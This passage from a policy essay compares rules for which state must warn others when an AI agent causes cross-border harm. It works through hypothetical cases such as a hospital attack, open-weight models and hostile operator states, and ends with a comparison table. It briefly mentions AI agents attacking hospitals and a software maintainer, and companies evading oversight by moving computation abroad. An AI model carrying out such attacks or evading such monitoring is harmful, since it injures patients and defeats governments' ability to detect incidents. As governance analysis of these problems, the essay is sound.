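*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Governments would pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and tell a designated authority how much computing each one used, and member states would be ultimately responsible for enforcement.

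A record of computing use would help State B find an undeclared training project but not recognise the hospital attack, because the agent might use no more computing than an ordinary customer. Scholefield and colleagues separately recommend requiring companies to report harm caused by AI and allowing citizens to do so, but their list of treaty provisions includes no duty for one state to warn another.

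*From Compute to Coercion* starts from the duty of due diligence instead. It argues that where states have this duty, they could fulfil it by regulating cloud companies, for example by requiring them to check customers' identities, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access. How much the state must require would depend on how likely and severe the harm was, what the provider knew, how much control it had and what it could reasonably do.

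This sliding scale is fair to State B, which would have only a limited duty if its cloud companies could see little. It would also encourage State B to prepare, since a state that never required cloud companies to keep records would find it hard to claim that it had done what it reasonably could. But officials in State B could not tell in advance how much they had to do, and a reluctant government would always find a factor in its favour. The argument also depends on states accepting due diligence in cyberspace, which the United States does not.

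The easiest way to escape any host-state duty is to rent computers in another country. An agent can move within minutes, though a training run that needs a giant data centre is hard to move. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Baker and colleagues treat getting every state with large AI data centres to participate as an unsolved problem.

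### The affected state notifies

As under the health regulations, State C could warn others quickly, because its hospitals know at once that something has failed. A company also can't avoid the rule by moving its headquarters or servers, because the duty falls on the state where the harm occurs. In the two Russian campaigns, the developers' own systems showed nothing, so the countries under attack were better placed to warn others than any developer state.

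But the first country harmed gets no warning under this rule. The rule helps only the next country, and only if the first one realises that an AI model was involved. Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach, and Gomez and colleagues note that medical records are unlikely to show systematically when a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. A country could have thousands of such patients and see only a rise in admissions.

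Countries also differ greatly in what they can detect. The study could not apply one of its own criteria, whether the affected country could cope on its own, because nobody has assessed national capacity to handle AI incidents in advance. In health, by contrast, 196 states report every year on 15 kinds of capacity. A small country with one overworked cybersecurity team would fairly often break a rule requiring affected states to notify, mostly through no fault of its own.

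Victims also have reasons to stay silent. A health ministry might not want patients to learn how weak its systems were, or other attackers to find out before the repairs were finished. These reasons are probably weaker than State A's, because State C needs outside help and has to describe the problem to get it.

### Whichever state learns first notifies

The ten incidents are the best evidence for this rule. Companies, police, outside researchers, journalists and intelligence agencies each noticed some of them, and no rule that names a single state in advance would have used all of that knowledge. Under this rule, officials would also not have to spend the first hour arguing about whose incident it was.

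The word "first" causes trouble because a government usually can't tell whether another one already knows. It might assume it came second and stay silent. A better version would put the duty on any state that knows, though this would lead to some duplicate warnings.

Even under that version, a state can avoid the duty to notify by not finding out about an incident, as it can under the similar rule in the law of the sea. A company could move to a state with no reporting law, or not tell anyone about the incident.

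A government may have learned of the attack by spying, for example if its intelligence service broke into the company's network. The service would then want to say as little as possible, because a prompt and detailed warning to State C might reveal the break-in to State A. States could agree that such a warning may leave out how the sender knows about the attack. State C might doubt so vague a warning, but the hospitals would still know where to look.

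The spying government would know about the attack but could not order the company to halt the agent. The rule also doesn't settle who has to follow up the first call.

### One lead state, with back-up duties

In a layered rule, the lead state could be the one with jurisdiction over whoever was running the model. This would be State A if the company was running its own agent, and State D if a customer or an outside tester was running it. The lead state would have to warn the states at risk, send corrections as facts came in, and require its companies to report to it. Because it would have a duty to find out, it could not defend itself by saying nobody had told it.

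Any other state with useful information would have to pass it on at once to State C and to a shared office. If this duty began only after State A, the lead, had missed a deadline, State C would spend the most important hours waiting. Negotiators might still prefer such a back-up duty because it would avoid duplicates. Aviation already uses back-up notification for serious incidents that the state of occurrence hasn't noticed.

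A proposal in Just Security could provide some of the means for states to notify each other. It calls for a rapid response network among national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese counterpart. Once harm from an AI system spread from one country to another, members would have to share information about the incident within one or two days. The proposal also calls for notification agreements between major economies, which would not require a new international body.

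The institutes already have the technical staff, but the proposed members are mainly large or rich countries, and many victims will be elsewhere. An institute may also have caused the incident, as the British one did in July. The commitment would begin only when harm crossed a border, after the period when a warning was most useful.

The layered rule is longer and harder to negotiate than a rule that names one state, and a government that expects others to give notice may make less effort itself. A shared office could reduce this problem by showing its members which warnings it had received. Companies could also try to choose their lead state by having a foreign subsidiary start the run. Negotiators could prevent some of that by treating the parent company as the operator whenever its staff could stop the run.

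### Five harder cases

**Open-weight models.** Suppose a customer in State D downloads the model and runs it on machines there. State A's company has no logs and can't stop the agent, so a duty on the developer's state would produce no notification. Tran found the position of such upstream companies unsettled even for compensation. Under the layered rule, State D would lead, but it might not know the customer existed, and State C would probably have to raise the alarm. State A could still help by telling others how the model usually behaves and which safeguards people tend to remove.

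**Computing spread over several countries.** If the company's agent ran on machines in State B and five other countries, a host-state rule would require six states to notify, but each would have hardly any information because its cloud company would see only a small, ordinary-looking job. The connection to State A's company would be as clear as before. A worm powered by an open model would be a harder case, because each infected machine would make its country both a host and a victim, and there might be no company in control.

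When an institute in State D tests a model from State A, the institute usually sees the problem first. Under a developer-state rule, the news passes from the institute to the developer, then to State A's government and finally to State C. If State D took the lead, it could tell State C directly. State D would have to admit a mistake if the institute was its own agency, but governments don't always hide their mistakes. Britain published its account of the Mythos 5 incident within a week of discovering it.

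A treaty can't bind the developer's state, State A, if it never joins. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They discuss other researchers' proposal to encourage membership by having certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. If that worked, the host state, State B, would often be in the agreement even when State A was not, and its power to switch off the machines would matter more than any information State A chose to share.

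The operator state may itself be hostile. In the 2025 hacking campaign, hackers linked to China used an American model. If the operator state had to lead on notification, China would have had to warn the victims about hackers working for it, which no hostile government would do. A useful warning had to come from the American side, where Anthropic had detected the campaign. This is a strong argument against relying on the operator state alone, and for giving the developer state a back-up duty.

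Nobody identified who was running the agent that attacked the software maintainer or which model it used, so neither the operator's state nor the developer's state can be named. The affected state can describe what happened, and the host state can look up the account if someone traces the machine. That search would also fail if the attacker had paid with a stolen card or used a home computer.

The table shows who would warn State C, or other states at risk, in each case.

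| Case | Developer state | Host state | Affected state | Any state that knows | Lead state with back-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | A, once the company reports | B, but it probably sees too little | C warns others, without the cause | C about the harm; A once it knows | A leads; B and C add what they know |
| Open-weight model run in D | Nobody, since A has no logs | D, if it notices | C warns others | C; D if it learns | D leads if it knows; C is the likely back-up |
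| Computing in several countries | A, once the company reports | Many hosts, each with a fragment | C warns others | C; A once it knows | A leads; hosts trace and stop machines |
| Tester in D | A, after a detour | The host, if it notices | C, once harm appears | D, once the tester reports | D leads; A adds what the developer knows |
| A hostile or outside the agreement | Nobody | B, if it notices | C warns others | C, perhaps B | No lead; B and C act as back-ups |
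| Operator and model unknown | Nobody | The host, if someone traces the machine | C warns others | C, perhaps the host | No lead; C and the host act as back-ups |

The layered rule leaves the fewest complete gaps, partly because it combines the others. In the last two rows it no longer has a lead, and a warning depends on State C noticing the harm or State B noticing the traffic. If neither state does, changing which state must notify will not produce a warning.

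### What has been tested

The claims about who knows what have the most evidence. The ten-incident study, the European exercises and the known incidents of 2026 all suggest that developers can usually explain an incident when they run their own models. The study also suggests that outsiders often notice incidents first. The samples are small, and American companies are heavily represented.

Almost all the other claims rest on argument rather than evidence. Nobody has shown that host governments would detect a dangerous agent, or that the fear of looking complicit would make them report it. It is reasonable to expect companies to move their computing to avoid a strict duty, but no state has imposed such a duty on AI, so there is no record of this happening. Back-up duties are also untested for AI, and could either work as they do in aviation or give every government an excuse to wait.

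Governments could test some of this cheaply with table-top exercises, which Gomez and colleagues recommend running with many kinds of participants to check their own results. To test the five rules, officials playing States A, B, C and D would each receive only the information that their own companies and hospitals would have, and the organisers would time how long State C waited for a useful call under each rule. A one-day exercise would also show whether the officials playing State B ever worked out what their information meant.
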